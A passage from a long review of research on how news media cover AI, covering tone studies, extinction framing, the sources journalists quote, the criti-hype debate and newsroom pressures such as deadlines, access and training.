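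Extinction is also a minor part of the coverage examined in *Reframing Datafication*. Paganoni and Becerra (2026) used software to find topics in 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles, the latest from July 2024, and grouped the topics into six narratives, including business, surveillance and the politics of data. Extinction appears within a narrative they call "AI versus human", alongside articles on whether a machine can think, create or tell a joke.

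Opinion pages may give extinction more space. In Bruinsma and colleagues' small Swedish sample, about a quarter of the opinion pieces that argued about risk dealt with long-term dangers, including extinction. A reader who turns first to the opinion pages could reasonably think the press writes about extinction all the time, even though it might hardly appear in the business section.

None of these figures covers the period after October 2024. The main studies of 2025 coverage measure tone rather than how often articles mention extinction, so the share of articles mentioning it may have been much higher during the September 2026 wave.

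### Anxiety and inevitability

Some researchers doubt that "positive" and "negative" are useful labels for coverage. The Spanish newspaper *El País* ran a story headlined "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women", which describes a hopeful use of the technology in a grim setting. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, use this example to argue for measuring "AI anxiety" instead. This is the unease that comes from portraying AI as an independent, unexplainable being that people encounter rather than something they build.

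The researchers collected 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. They scored each headline on nine features, including whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether its verb normally describes a human action, and whether the headline referred to the future, was phrased as a question or mentioned a threat such as machines escaping control. Headlines that named few people and places also scored higher. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which condenses overlapping measurements into a few combined scores, and added those scores into one index from 0 to 10.

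"Will AI decide your future?" would score high because AI is the subject, the verb usually describes a human action, and the sentence is a question about the future that addresses the reader and names nobody. "Leeds hospital tests software that reads X-rays" would score low.

The index rose by 10.6% after ChatGPT's launch. It fell by 6.8% in the national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones, and the researchers suggest that regional newsrooms had less expertise when the subject suddenly became popular. However, the index rose by less than 61.4% in at least four of the five regional papers, and much of the regional rise probably comes from a change in the mix of papers. *La Voz de Galicia*, the least anxious of all ten papers, published roughly three quarters of the regional headlines before the launch but only about a third afterwards, because the other regional papers had barely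 covered AI until then.

The index also depends on a judgement about AI. Sanguinetti and Palomo treat the fear that AI might destroy civilisation as part of a misunderstanding of the technology. An accurate headline about the extinction statement would therefore tend to raise a newspaper's score. Someone who thinks the danger is real could accept every number in the study and still reject the conclusion that anxious headlines misrepresent AI.

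João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for a broader message in the AI coverage of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT but no simple hype. The coverage repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. The "drama" of the title is the struggle over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Magalhães and Smit argue that journalists take part in this struggle as well as report on it.

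Magalhães still criticises the press, arguing that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable and should have given more space to people who want to resist it. Measures of sentiment and danger frames would miss this kind of bias. For example, the sentence "AI will change every office, and nobody knows how" is neutral in tone and mentions no danger, but it implies that readers have no choice.

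### Why studies of tone disagree

Most of the older research found that press coverage of AI was favourable. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, who found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Later studies have found tones ranging from alarm to optimism.

Some of the later work covers 2025. For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) hand-coded a year of articles about AI in Danish companies. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports the tone of the articles that Carma analysed.

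| Study | Material | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three American dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Cautious tone |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Sentences about AI from 18 free news sites | June 2022 to May 2023 | More danger, with AI more often its source |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 1,682 headlines in ten newspapers | June 2022 to May 2023 | Mostly positive, but less so after ChatGPT |
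| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles in 12 newspapers and news sites | January 2022 to September 2024 | 33.1% negative in North America, 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Headlines and subheadings of 498 Danish articles | 2025 | 47% positive, 32% neutral, 21% negative |
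| Carma | 12,000 articles in 500 outlets | 2025 | 57% optimistic |

Some of these findings seem to conflict only because one describes the tone of coverage and another describes how that tone changed. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that negative sentiment rose by 59% after ChatGPT's launch and positive sentiment fell by 26%, yet positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. Their study therefore supports both the claim that coverage became more negative and the claim that it remained favourable overall.

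Carma's 57% and the 64% found by one of the coders for Ryazanov and colleagues also aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of all the articles Carma analysed, while the second is a share of sentences that already mention danger. An upbeat article about a bank's new software can count towards both if it includes a sentence about job losses.

Studies of headlines can also give different results from studies of full articles. Studies of full texts find danger more often because an article has twenty or thirty sentences in which somebody might mention a risk, while a headline has room for one idea, often that a company has launched something. Vestergaard and her co-authors coded only the headline and subheading, so a warning in the tenth paragraph did not affect their results.

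The tone a study finds can depend on its search terms. Vestergaard and colleagues kept only articles that linked AI to a Danish company, and a third of those were about company strategy. They found a more critical tone in articles about employees or regulation, and a more positive one in trade magazines than in the national news. A search for "AI" and "regulation" in the same newspapers would probably have found more negative coverage for the same year.

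Regional news habits also affect the coverage. Piper and Pearman compared newspapers and news sites in North America, China, India and the Middle East, using language models to identify each article's tone and moral. North American articles drew a cautionary moral more often than the rest, by 15.1 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers allowed for the more negative tone of North American articles. In North America, 33.1% of the articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles in which AI was not a main topic.

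If that comparison is sound, American newspapers are negative about most subjects and slightly less so about AI. But the comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and the models' instructions, as printed in the paper, were to assess how a story represents AI, which makes little sense for an article on another subject. A better test would use a random sample of other news and a question about its general tone.

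The period a study covers matters because a few months of heavy coverage, such as spring 2023, can dominate a short study like that of Ryazanov and colleagues. The American articles that Vicsek and colleagues found cautious were all published before ChatGPT's release, so their tone can't be a reaction to it. The tone of Dutch coverage stayed fairly stable after the launch, so not every country's press became more negative.

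Finally, researchers set different thresholds for calling a text neutral. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* classifies more than three quarters of its headlines as neutral, while the Danish coders did so for a third of their articles. The shares of positive texts, 18.3% of the headlines and 47% of the Danish articles, therefore don't show that the Danish press was more than twice as positive. The ratio of positive to negative texts is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the headlines were more positive, at 3.6 to 1 against 2.2 to 1 for the Danish articles.

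By these figures, coverage in 2025 was more often positive than negative, although the Danish study covers only business news and CARMA is a commercial firm that sells media analysis. Marketing-Interactive reports that caution was slowly growing. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) continues the series with 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, and looks more closely at military uses of AI and a backlash among young people. It ends before the September wave, when news about AI and extinction reached many more people.

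## Who is quoted about AI

The tone of a story depends partly on who supplies its facts and quotations. When a company launches a model, reporters get most of these from the company, and outsiders can say little until they know what the company has made.

### From launch to story

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company's own tests suggest that criminals could use the model to break into hospital computers.

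The company first publishes an announcement, usually a blog post and a press release. Developers of leading models often add a system card, a long technical document with the results of their safety tests. The company could put the hospital finding in the first line of the press release, put it on page 90 of the system card, or leave it out. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic made a similar point the main news. In a statement quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it said that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available.

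Exaggeration in press releases can carry over into the news. In 2014 researchers examined 462 releases from British universities for *The British Medical Journal* and found exaggerated advice in 40% of them. News reports were more likely to contain exaggeration when the release did, according to ACSH's *Blame Academia for Junk Science and Media Hype?*. Those releases were about health, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to AI, but technology reporters also work from press releases.

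Before a big launch, the company may brief some reporters under an embargo, which means they see the material early and agree not to publish before a set time. A careful reporter can use the extra day to read the system card and find the hospital result. But the company decides which reporters get early access, and some embargoes forbid them to show the material to outside experts.

The company also chooses what to demonstrate. An employee might show the reporter the model repairing a flaw in a hospital's software rather than exploiting one. A reporter who can use the model on their own may find something the company didn't plan to show, as Kevin Roose did with Bing's chatbot in 2023.

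The article then quotes an executive, who may raise the danger unprompted, answer a question about it, or return to the benefits. An editor can still cut the answer for length.

If there is time, the reporter then calls someone outside the company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them. Outside researchers who have never used the model can't say whether it could break into a hospital's computer network, so they will probably talk about AI risks in general. This may be one reason Ryazanov and his co-authors found unspecified threats in coverage after ChatGPT's launch.

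Other newsrooms then rewrite the first stories. In interviews for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), some British technology journalists admitted reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles. The rewrites will probably miss the hospital finding if the first reporters missed it, and if those reporters quoted an expert's offhand remark about it, a dozen outlets may print the remark without anyone checking it.

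### Companies, academics and campaigners

Companies dominated AI news in Britain well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and is the usual baseline for later work. An industry product, announcement or initiative prompted nearly 60% of the articles, and the products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Industry accounted for 33% of the distinct sources and universities for about 17%.

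Industry sources outnumbered government sources by six to one, and most of them were chief executives or other senior managers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Industry products were the subject of 60% of the articles, but only 33% of the sources came from industry, which shows that companies influenced the choice of subject more than the choice of speakers.

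The Reuters Institute reports that researchers in Canada found a similar pattern, with AI treated more as business news than as science and "very few critical voices" in the established media.

A professor quoted about AI may not offer an independent opinion. For the 2019 follow-up, the Reuters Institute researchers used Google Scholar to list the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. They counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each person in connection with AI since 1980. Ten people received 77% of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. More than half of the scholars in each country had no mentions.

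Industry ties predicted how often scholars were mentioned in the news, but academic citations did not. The 16% of scholars with an industry affiliation received 65% of the news mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. In a statistical model, industry affiliation was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, with a wide margin of error.

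Company press offices may help explain this. One journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also hire academics who are already famous, and one journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Scientists can also be mentioned without being quoted, so one who runs a company could score highly by being the subject of business stories.

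*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat's fuller report on the same research, found that only 6% came from civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups. Musk and Sam Altman were among the people the newspaper covered most.

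Barakat also noticed that articles labeled their sources differently. Some described people from technology companies simply as AI experts, while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert". Critics from civil society sometimes appeared as an unnamed group that "warn" about something, so readers learn that somebody is worried, but not who they are or what evidence they have.

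The 67% is much higher than the British 33%, but the figures come from different countries and Barakat studied one newspaper for three months, so they don't show that companies' share doubled. Coverage that quotes many company voices can still be negative, because an OpenAI engineer who warns about catastrophe counts as industry, as Geoffrey Hinton did until he left Google.

The balance was quite different in Germany. For *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues collected 905 articles about text-writing AI, published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. They found 1,247 cases of a person making a statement about the technology. Of these speakers, 30.1% came from business, 29.8% from science and 12.0% from politics. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32, but five out of six people appeared only once. One possible reason for the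 contrast with *The New York Times* is that most leading chatbot companies are American, so American reporters cover them as domestic businesses.

Lüders and colleagues also sorted the speakers by what they knew. Among those with relevant expertise, about 41% knew how to develop AI systems, 25% offered ethical judgements, and 20% had studied how the technology works and what it does. The shortage of this last group matters for stories about danger, because an ethicist can say whether a risk is acceptable only after someone has found out whether the model can do what people fear. The classification is tentative, because the two coders agreed less often than researchers normally require.

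At first, German newspapers mostly quoted people who used chatbots or felt their effects. In April 2023, developers overtook this group, making up 35% of speakers. People making ethical judgements rose to 18%, while users fell to 15%. The researchers suggest that the pause letter of March 2023 caused the shift because people began to see chatbots as something experts needed to assess, rather than as a handy tool. GPT-4's release that month may also have caused it.

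Opinion pages give academics more room. Of the 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI that Bruinsma and colleagues collected, academics wrote 31, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. The other four had both academic and company authors. The prominence of academics is unusual in Sweden, where political parties have traditionally led public opinion, including on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s.

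Academics alone wrote eight of the 11 pieces about long-term danger, and company authors helped write the other three. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. The academics who wrote about long-term danger mostly worked in mathematics, economics or philosophy. None of the 15 computer scientists wrote about it, and 13 of them wrote about short-term risks. They may have had better reasons to doubt the long-term danger, or they may have preferred problems they could already study. Moa Johansson, one of the study's authors, had argued in a co-written piece that scare stories about AI hide the real problems. Another team member classified that piece.

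### Do sources change the tone?

Vicsek's team recorded whether each of 208 articles from three American newspapers stressed the benefits or the drawbacks of AI, and whether the people it cited were invested in the product discussed. "Invested" covered company staff and university researchers describing a system they had built.

| People cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
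| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% |

Articles tended to be more favourable the more they relied on people with a stake in the product. Vicsek and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped articles by who they cited. Drawbacks dominated 30% of the articles that cited someone from a company, 56% of those that cited a former employee and 63% of those that cited a politician or official. Only eight articles cited an activist, and drawbacks dominated seven of them.

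The subject of a story affects both who is quoted and the tone, so a link between the two does not show that the sources caused the tone. Suppose a newspaper runs 50 stories about launches, 40 of them favourable, and 50 about lawsuits, five of them favourable. Its reporters quote only company staff in the launch stories and only outsiders in the lawsuit stories. Then 80% of the stories with company sources are favourable, compared with 10% of the rest, even if the quotations made no difference to the tone.

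Reporters also choose sources to suit an angle they already have. Someone investigating a faulty facial recognition system will look for people it has harmed, and the manufacturer may refuse to comment. The article then lacks an invested source because it is critical, not the other way around. The bottom row of the table also includes articles that cited nobody, and a columnist who quotes no one is free to be harsh.

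Benefits dominated 58% of the articles in *The Wall Street Journal* but only 29% of those in *The Washington Post*. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% of those in *The New York Times* stressed costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues read these articles closely and found that reporters had added criticism of their own. The sample is small, with 52 such articles across the three papers, but the results suggest that a newspaper can rely on company sources without adopting their view.

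A better comparison would check whether, among many reports of the same launch, those with outside sources mention more drawbacks. An editor could also give a random half of the reporters a list of independent experts to call. If those reporters' articles differed from the others on average, the list would be the likely cause.

### Warnings as advertising

Company executives don't only praise their products. Several signed the extinction statement of May 2023, and some critics regard such warnings as advertising.

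The argument grew out of criti-hype, a term the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims as threats. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta, the owner of Facebook, attracts investors with the idea that its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is therefore repeating its sales pitch. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a related complaint Vinsel made in 2024, that many academic critics study hyped technologies that few people use yet and neglect those already doing harm.

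Later critics applied the idea to warnings from the companies themselves. They reasoned that a machine able to threaten civilisation must be very powerful, and therefore worth buying before one's competitors do. In April 2023 the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI was betting on contracts with large companies, and that to win them it had to convince those companies they needed AI to survive a coming upheaval. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes this argument, along with a complaint that Altman had recently talked of leaving the European market over proposed rules on training data. On this view, talk of a distant catastrophe also draws attention away from rules that would cost the company money now. Critics were still making the charge three years later, including Kayser-Bril (2026) in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s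 most successful strategy*.

Merchant's argument explains how fear could sell contracts, but it is not evidence that fear did. Showing that would require data that orders or investment rose more after a warning than after an ordinary launch. Warnings can also put people off. Axios observes that the obvious response to a company that predicts dangerous AI is to ask why it is racing to build it. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes executives as baffled that the public believed them. A warning might still appeal to a corporate buyer while alarming everyone else.

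Executives' private beliefs are harder to establish, but their record gives some clues. In 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but not extinction. Both facts come from *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

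Altman dropped the subject of extinction at a hearing in Congress, which is odd if he used it mainly as publicity. A sceptic could answer that he had reason to sound less frightening there, because legislators write rules and don't buy chatbots. But other executives with a great deal to gain from AI, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, have dismissed the fear of extinction, when they would have had reason to repeat the warnings if these were simply good for business.

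Many people who warn about extinction don't work for AI companies. More than 350 people signed the 2023 statement, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* lists researchers and ethicists as well as executives among them. That year Lina Khan, who chaired the American consumer protection agency, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15%. If Anyone Builds It adds that researchers, including the people behind the website, gave such warnings years before today's AI companies existed. The criti-hype argument that warnings serve as product advertising doesn't fit those cases. Still, campaigners and academics can have their own interest in giving a warning, since it can bring them attention, donations and book sales.

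A warning is more persuasive when the speaker gives something up to make it. An executive gives up very little by signing a one-sentence statement. Hinton gave up his post at Google, although he was 75 and close to retirement. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least for a time, but in doing so it also signaled to potential customers how capable the model was. The same decision can be both a sacrifice and good publicity, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the sacrifice alone.

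A warning may be true even if the motive for giving it is purely selfish. A roofer who says your roof leaks will profit if you believe him, but you can check whether he is right by looking in the attic. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that knowing whether a warning about AI is profitable can help us a little in judging how far to trust the person giving it, but not in judging whether the danger exists.

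A chief executive's warning about AI is weak evidence by itself, but it gives journalists a reason to ask for better evidence. If a company says its model could break into hospital computers, a reporter can ask for the test results and find a security researcher willing to repeat the tests on a copy of a hospital's system. Until the model is public, the researcher would need the company's permission to use it.

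## What journalists say about deadlines, competition and careers

A security researcher may need weeks to repeat a company's tests of a new AI model, but a reporter who learns of the model in the morning may have to file a story by lunchtime. Several research teams have asked journalists about deadlines and competition. The answers explain how a deadline or a rival's scoop could change a story about AI, but they don't show how often this happens.

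### The interviews and the survey

Four studies provide most of the evidence, and two of them predate ChatGPT. For *Balancing Product Reviews, Traffic Targets, and Industry Criticism*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2020) conducted semi-structured interviews with British technology journalists and editors. They analysed the answers using the hierarchy of influences, a model that sorts the pressures on news into levels, from the individual reporter through newsroom routines and the employer to society at large. They concluded that technology journalism is still "interlaced with the technology industry", which may make independent reporting harder.

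The Canadian interviews come from Shaping AI, an international research project. Its Canadian team listed 60 people who had covered AI in established media between 2012 and 2021, contacted the most prominent, and interviewed 14 of them in the summer of 2021. According to Blottiere's (2022) master's thesis based on these interviews, *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées*, each lasted one to two hours. The 19 questions covered each person's background and career, controversies about AI, and the people and institutions involved in AI. One of the 14 was a woman, and six were freelancers.

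For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 journalists in China between February and September 2024. Fifteen worked for national, provincial or municipal media, and only two mainly covered technology. Among other things, Kuai asked whether they had had difficulty covering AI, whether they thought there was hype around it, and how they saw their own role.

*From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025) reports a survey of 90 journalists in 32 countries and interviews with 12 experts on AI and society. The journalists volunteered to take part, and half had written at least one story about AI. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, commissioned the study to guide its training for reporters who cover AI, so it had a reason to look for gaps in training. Neither deadlines nor competition appears in the published list of barriers to in-depth reporting,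 so the survey can't show whether they matter more or less than training does.

### Speed

Deadlines limit reporters to material they can get quickly. A reporter at a private Chinese technology outlet told Kuai that journalists get less and less time for each assignment and have to constantly produce many pieces. One of the Canadian journalists had a week at most, and sometimes only a few days, to gather information, do interviews and file the story.

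Suppose a company announces at nine o'clock that its new model can do the work of a junior accountant, and an editor wants 600 words by noon. The reporter has time to read the announcement and call the company, but not to find an accounting firm that has tried the model, so the story relies on the company's word. If the company had announced that the model could help criminals forge accounts, the same reporter would have written an alarming story on equally thin evidence. A tight deadline favours whoever speaks first, which on launch days is usually the company. Deadlines therefore push coverage mostly towards promotion, but towards alarm when the day's news begins with a warning.

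Haste also leads to little follow-up coverage. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* (2026), the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that "the system rewards what's new to the marketplace". Porto thinks AI coverage lacks follow-up stories on whether a product worked and whether anyone adopted it. By the time the answers are known, the newsroom has moved on. This mostly helps companies, because failed products get little attention. It can also protect people who raised false alarms, since nobody goes back to check whether the predicted harm occurred.

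Kuai's interviewees described their AI coverage as driven by events such as summits, product launches, cases of misuse and new regulations. They said they rarely treated AI as a subject in its own right. This supports the idea that launches work as news pegs, but launches were only one of several pegs.

### Matching a rival's story

Reporters also watch one another. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, told Straight Arrow News that journalists have shown a "swarming effect" since Twitter became popular, because a subject that fills their feed seems to be on everyone's mind. A Canadian journalist told Blottiere's team that colleagues on the technology beat gradually come to resemble each other, until they all know what counts as news and which angle to take.

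The Pulitzer Center's survey suggests that an angle may also spread because journalists read each other's coverage. When asked where they get information about AI, 63% of the journalists named news websites, the most common answer. Academic journals came second at 49%, and 32% named social media posts by technology companies. If reporters learn about AI largely from other reporters, early mistakes can spread easily.

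When journalists follow their rivals, they make a spike in coverage bigger, but whether they spread praise or alarm depends on which angle is popular at the time. In 2021 the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studied technology news through content analysis and interviews with leading journalists and publicists, described how its tone had reversed. In *Thank you, Lance*, Weiss-Blatt recalls that earlier coverage focused on product launches and was mainly positive. The "techlash", a wave of criticism of the large technology companies, followed. In *Thank you, Robert* (2021), Weiss-Blatt mentions pack journalism and says that "tech journalists are now looking for harm".

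Competition also makes reporters want something their rivals lack. According to Cision (2024), 55% of technology journalists wanted exclusives from public relations staff, and 77% wanted press releases, which every newsroom receives. Cision sells software to publicists, so it has an interest in showing that press releases are welcome. Reporters need releases to keep up with rivals and exclusives to beat them, and they get both from the companies they cover.

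### Access to companies

A company can reward a reporter with an early look at a product or punish one by not returning calls. The Daily Dot reports that John McDermott, an *Esquire* journalist, used to have direct access to senior technology executives. After he published a series of exposés on Google's advertising technology, the company's contact with him shrank to one spokeswoman, who insisted on speaking off the record. McDermott said that for a reporter who relies on access, this "can be disastrous".

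In China the pressure can be more direct. The reporter at the private technology outlet told Kuai that after a fairly negative story, a company's publicists immediately contact the journalist and try to have it withdrawn. Some news organisations may also have taken investment from the companies they cover. When this reporter got inside information about a major technology company, they would usually ask a supervisor whether publishing it might cause trouble. Presumably some stories are dropped at that point, and content analyses miss them because they only cover published work.

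Journalists disagree about how close to get to the companies they cover. Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for *The Atlantic* and in a newsletter, argues in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (May 2026) that too few technology reporters live in San Francisco. "You wouldn't cover the White House from San Francisco," Sun says. Sun also thinks reporters should accept that executives mean what they say, even when the executives are wrong. The writer and podcaster Ed Zitron replies with a line about music critics from the film *Almost Famous*, "You cannot make friends with the rock stars," and argues that companies have every incentive to mislead reporters.

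Reporters who depend on access to AI companies have an incentive to promote them and to keep quiet about their conduct. This needn't discourage stories about extinction, because several chief executives discuss that subject freely. Investigating the low pay of the workers who label a company's training data puts a reporter's access at greater risk than quoting an executive's warning about extinction. Dependence on access could therefore shift coverage from harms a company is causing now to ones that may come later. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a test would be useful because critics of "doom" stories usually blame editors' taste for drama.

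### Training and specialist desks

When Fermiano and Goerg asked what stopped journalists in their region from reporting on AI in depth, the most common answers were about knowledge:

| Barrier | Share of the 90 journalists |
|---|---|
| No training in holding AI and its makers to account | 53% |
| Poor understanding of basic AI concepts | 51% |
| The subject seems too complex | 40% |
| Little awareness or support in the newsroom | 39% |
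| Difficulty getting data or sources | 34% |
| Too few local examples to learn from | 30% |
| Little interest among the audience | 18% |
| Too much hype about AI | 18% |

A reporter who can't judge a technical claim has to rely on someone else's judgement. One of the Canadian journalists asked who could be better placed to talk about AI than the person making it (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*). Reporters who think this way will tend to repeat a developer's optimism or fears.

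One of the Pulitzer Center's experts described calls from journalists without training who sense that they ought to be worried about a system but don't know why. They ask, in effect, "could you just kind of tell me why this is bad?" The resulting story is critical but no deeper than a rewritten press release. Such calls may be another source of the vague references to "the dangers of AI" that became more common after ChatGPT's launch.

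Specialist desks could supply the missing knowledge, but they cost money. The Montreal newspaper *La Presse* once had a small weekly technology section, which covered everything from telephones to video games. The newspaper closed the section because it took a lot of work and brought in too little advertising, and coverage moved to the business pages. All the Canadian interviewees told Blottiere's team that their outlets treated technology as a branch of business news. One described the coverage as a stream of stories about who had raised money and which executives had left.

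A business desk naturally asks what AI can do for companies, which favours promotion and leaves out questions a labour or science reporter would ask. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* links uncritical coverage, which surged around events and then lapsed, to a lack of expert writers. The link is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the articles without interviewing their writers.

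### Editors and drama

Reporters have to persuade editors that people will read a story. One Canadian journalist described looking for novelty and a "wow effect" that would draw readers to the main subject. Another recalled choosing AI as a buzzword few people understood. The label attracted attention even when the technology was not really AI.

The drama described in these interviews was mostly wonder. A French-speaking journalist called technology reporters "apostles of technology" and estimated that about 90% of their coverage of new inventions had this "wow" tone, while the other 10% dealt with business problems or abuses such as facial recognition in China. This is one person's impression from before ChatGPT, but it suggests that dramatic coverage isn't always frightening.

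Frightening stories also attract readers. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) reports interviews with researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology. Many had met journalists who wanted quotations for a story they had already chosen. One journalist asked a researcher for the worst things that could happen. The researcher stressed that such things never happen, but the article became a list of five horrible possibilities "with nothing about the hedging". Sources have their own reasons to blame the press, though the study also notes that journalists are often not at fault when scientific details are left out.

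The Pulitzer Center's experts also complained about drama. One said a famous person's bold statement makes ripples, like a big rock thrown into a lake, and is easy to report. Some of them thought journalists gave too much attention to existential risk and too little to bias, privacy and work. Existential risk ranked low in the counts by Allaham and colleagues, so such stories may be memorable without being common. The experts were hardly neutral either, since Fermiano and Goerg classified the largest group of them as critics who saw AI's impact as mostly negative.

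Zitron told The Objective that the problem lay largely with editors who "don't want to rock the boat". A cautious editor will drop an accusation that might bring a complaint from a large company, but may be happy to print a professor's warning about the distant future, which accuses no one specific.

### From one reporter to every beat

Before ChatGPT, AI was a specialist subject even at some of the largest newspapers. "When ChatGPT hit, I was essentially the only reporter covering this stuff," Cade Metz of *The New York Times* told The Objective. Metz presumably meant the technology behind chatbots, since colleagues such as Kashmir Hill were already writing about facial recognition. In Canada, one editor asked a single reporter to cover AI as a beat and be the person the newsroom consulted about it, and reminded the reporter to approach it from the business section's perspective.

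When so few people cover a subject, their contacts and judgement largely decide what readers hear about it. If a newspaper's only specialist finds a danger unconvincing, the newspaper may barely mention it. A shortage of reporters who understood chatbots may also partly explain why coverage took two months to build up after ChatGPT's launch, although no study has checked this.

AI then spread through the newsroom. Metz compares the change with the rise of the internet in the 1990s: "It suddenly becomes part of everyone's beat." For the Chinese interviews from 2024, Kuai spoke to education, culture, legal and finance reporters who had all come across AI in their work. Education reporters write about cheating and legal reporters about fraud, but no established beat covers extinction. The spread should therefore increase stories about everyday harms more than stories about extinction, and it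 means that people new to the technology write many of them.

In the Pulitzer Center's survey, 61% of respondents could not name a leading AI reporter in their region. At least two people named each of Karen Hao, Hill and Billy Perrigo of *TIME*, who all built their reputations partly on critical reporting. Hao was the first journalist to profile OpenAI and was writing a book about the company. Hill had written a book about facial recognition, and Perrigo won an Orwell Prize for "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop". Their success suggests that career rewards can work against promotional coverage of AI. However, the survey's respondents came through an organisation that supports this kind of journalism, so they may admire it more than most editors do.

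Journalists who specialise in AI also have some reason to favour large claims, whether hopeful or frightening, because scoops and books do better when their subject is important. A publisher is more likely to buy a book about a technology that will transform or endanger the world than one about a modestly useful office tool, and a newspaper won't keep an AI beat if AI turns out to be dull. But there is also an audience for scepticism about such claims, as Zitron's newsletter and podcast show.

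The share of journalists in Britain with permanent contracts fell from 74% to 65% over eight years, according to *UK Journalists in the 2020s*, while freelancing grew. Freelancers have to sell each story separately, so it is harder for them than for permanent staff to spend a month on an investigation that might come to nothing or end in a dispute with a company's lawyers. This insecurity seems more likely to lead to safe stories than alarming ones.

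Journalists may also have a personal stake in the technology. Perreault (2025), in *Chatbots as Artificial Intermediaries*, observes that chatbots threaten journalists' role in passing information to the public, and that journalists would "naturally feel the impulse" to lean into hype. Reporters who fear being replaced may find it easy to believe that chatbots will replace other people too.

### What interviews can show

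People are better at seeing pressure on others than on themselves. They are also reluctant to admit embarrassing motives. Any journalist can complain about deadlines without losing face, but few would tell a researcher that they exaggerated a danger to get on the front page. Interviews therefore probably give too much weight to outside constraints and too little to ambition. Kuai's published list of questions includes none about scoops, promotion or rivals.

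The wording of a question also affects what people admit. Most of Kuai's interviewees rejected the label "hype" for their own coverage. Yet one, from a national news agency, said reporters were inclined to view AI positively because it counted as a new productive force. Another, from a municipal newspaper, said that the news media does not lie but "selectively tells the truth". They acknowledged a slant that a tally of the answers about hype would have missed, and they saw it as a service to the country.

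Surveys are similarly limited, because they measure only the influence that journalists notice and are willing to report. In a British survey published by the Reuters Institute, 13% of journalists said their personal values and beliefs were extremely influential on their work, and 25% said they were very influential.

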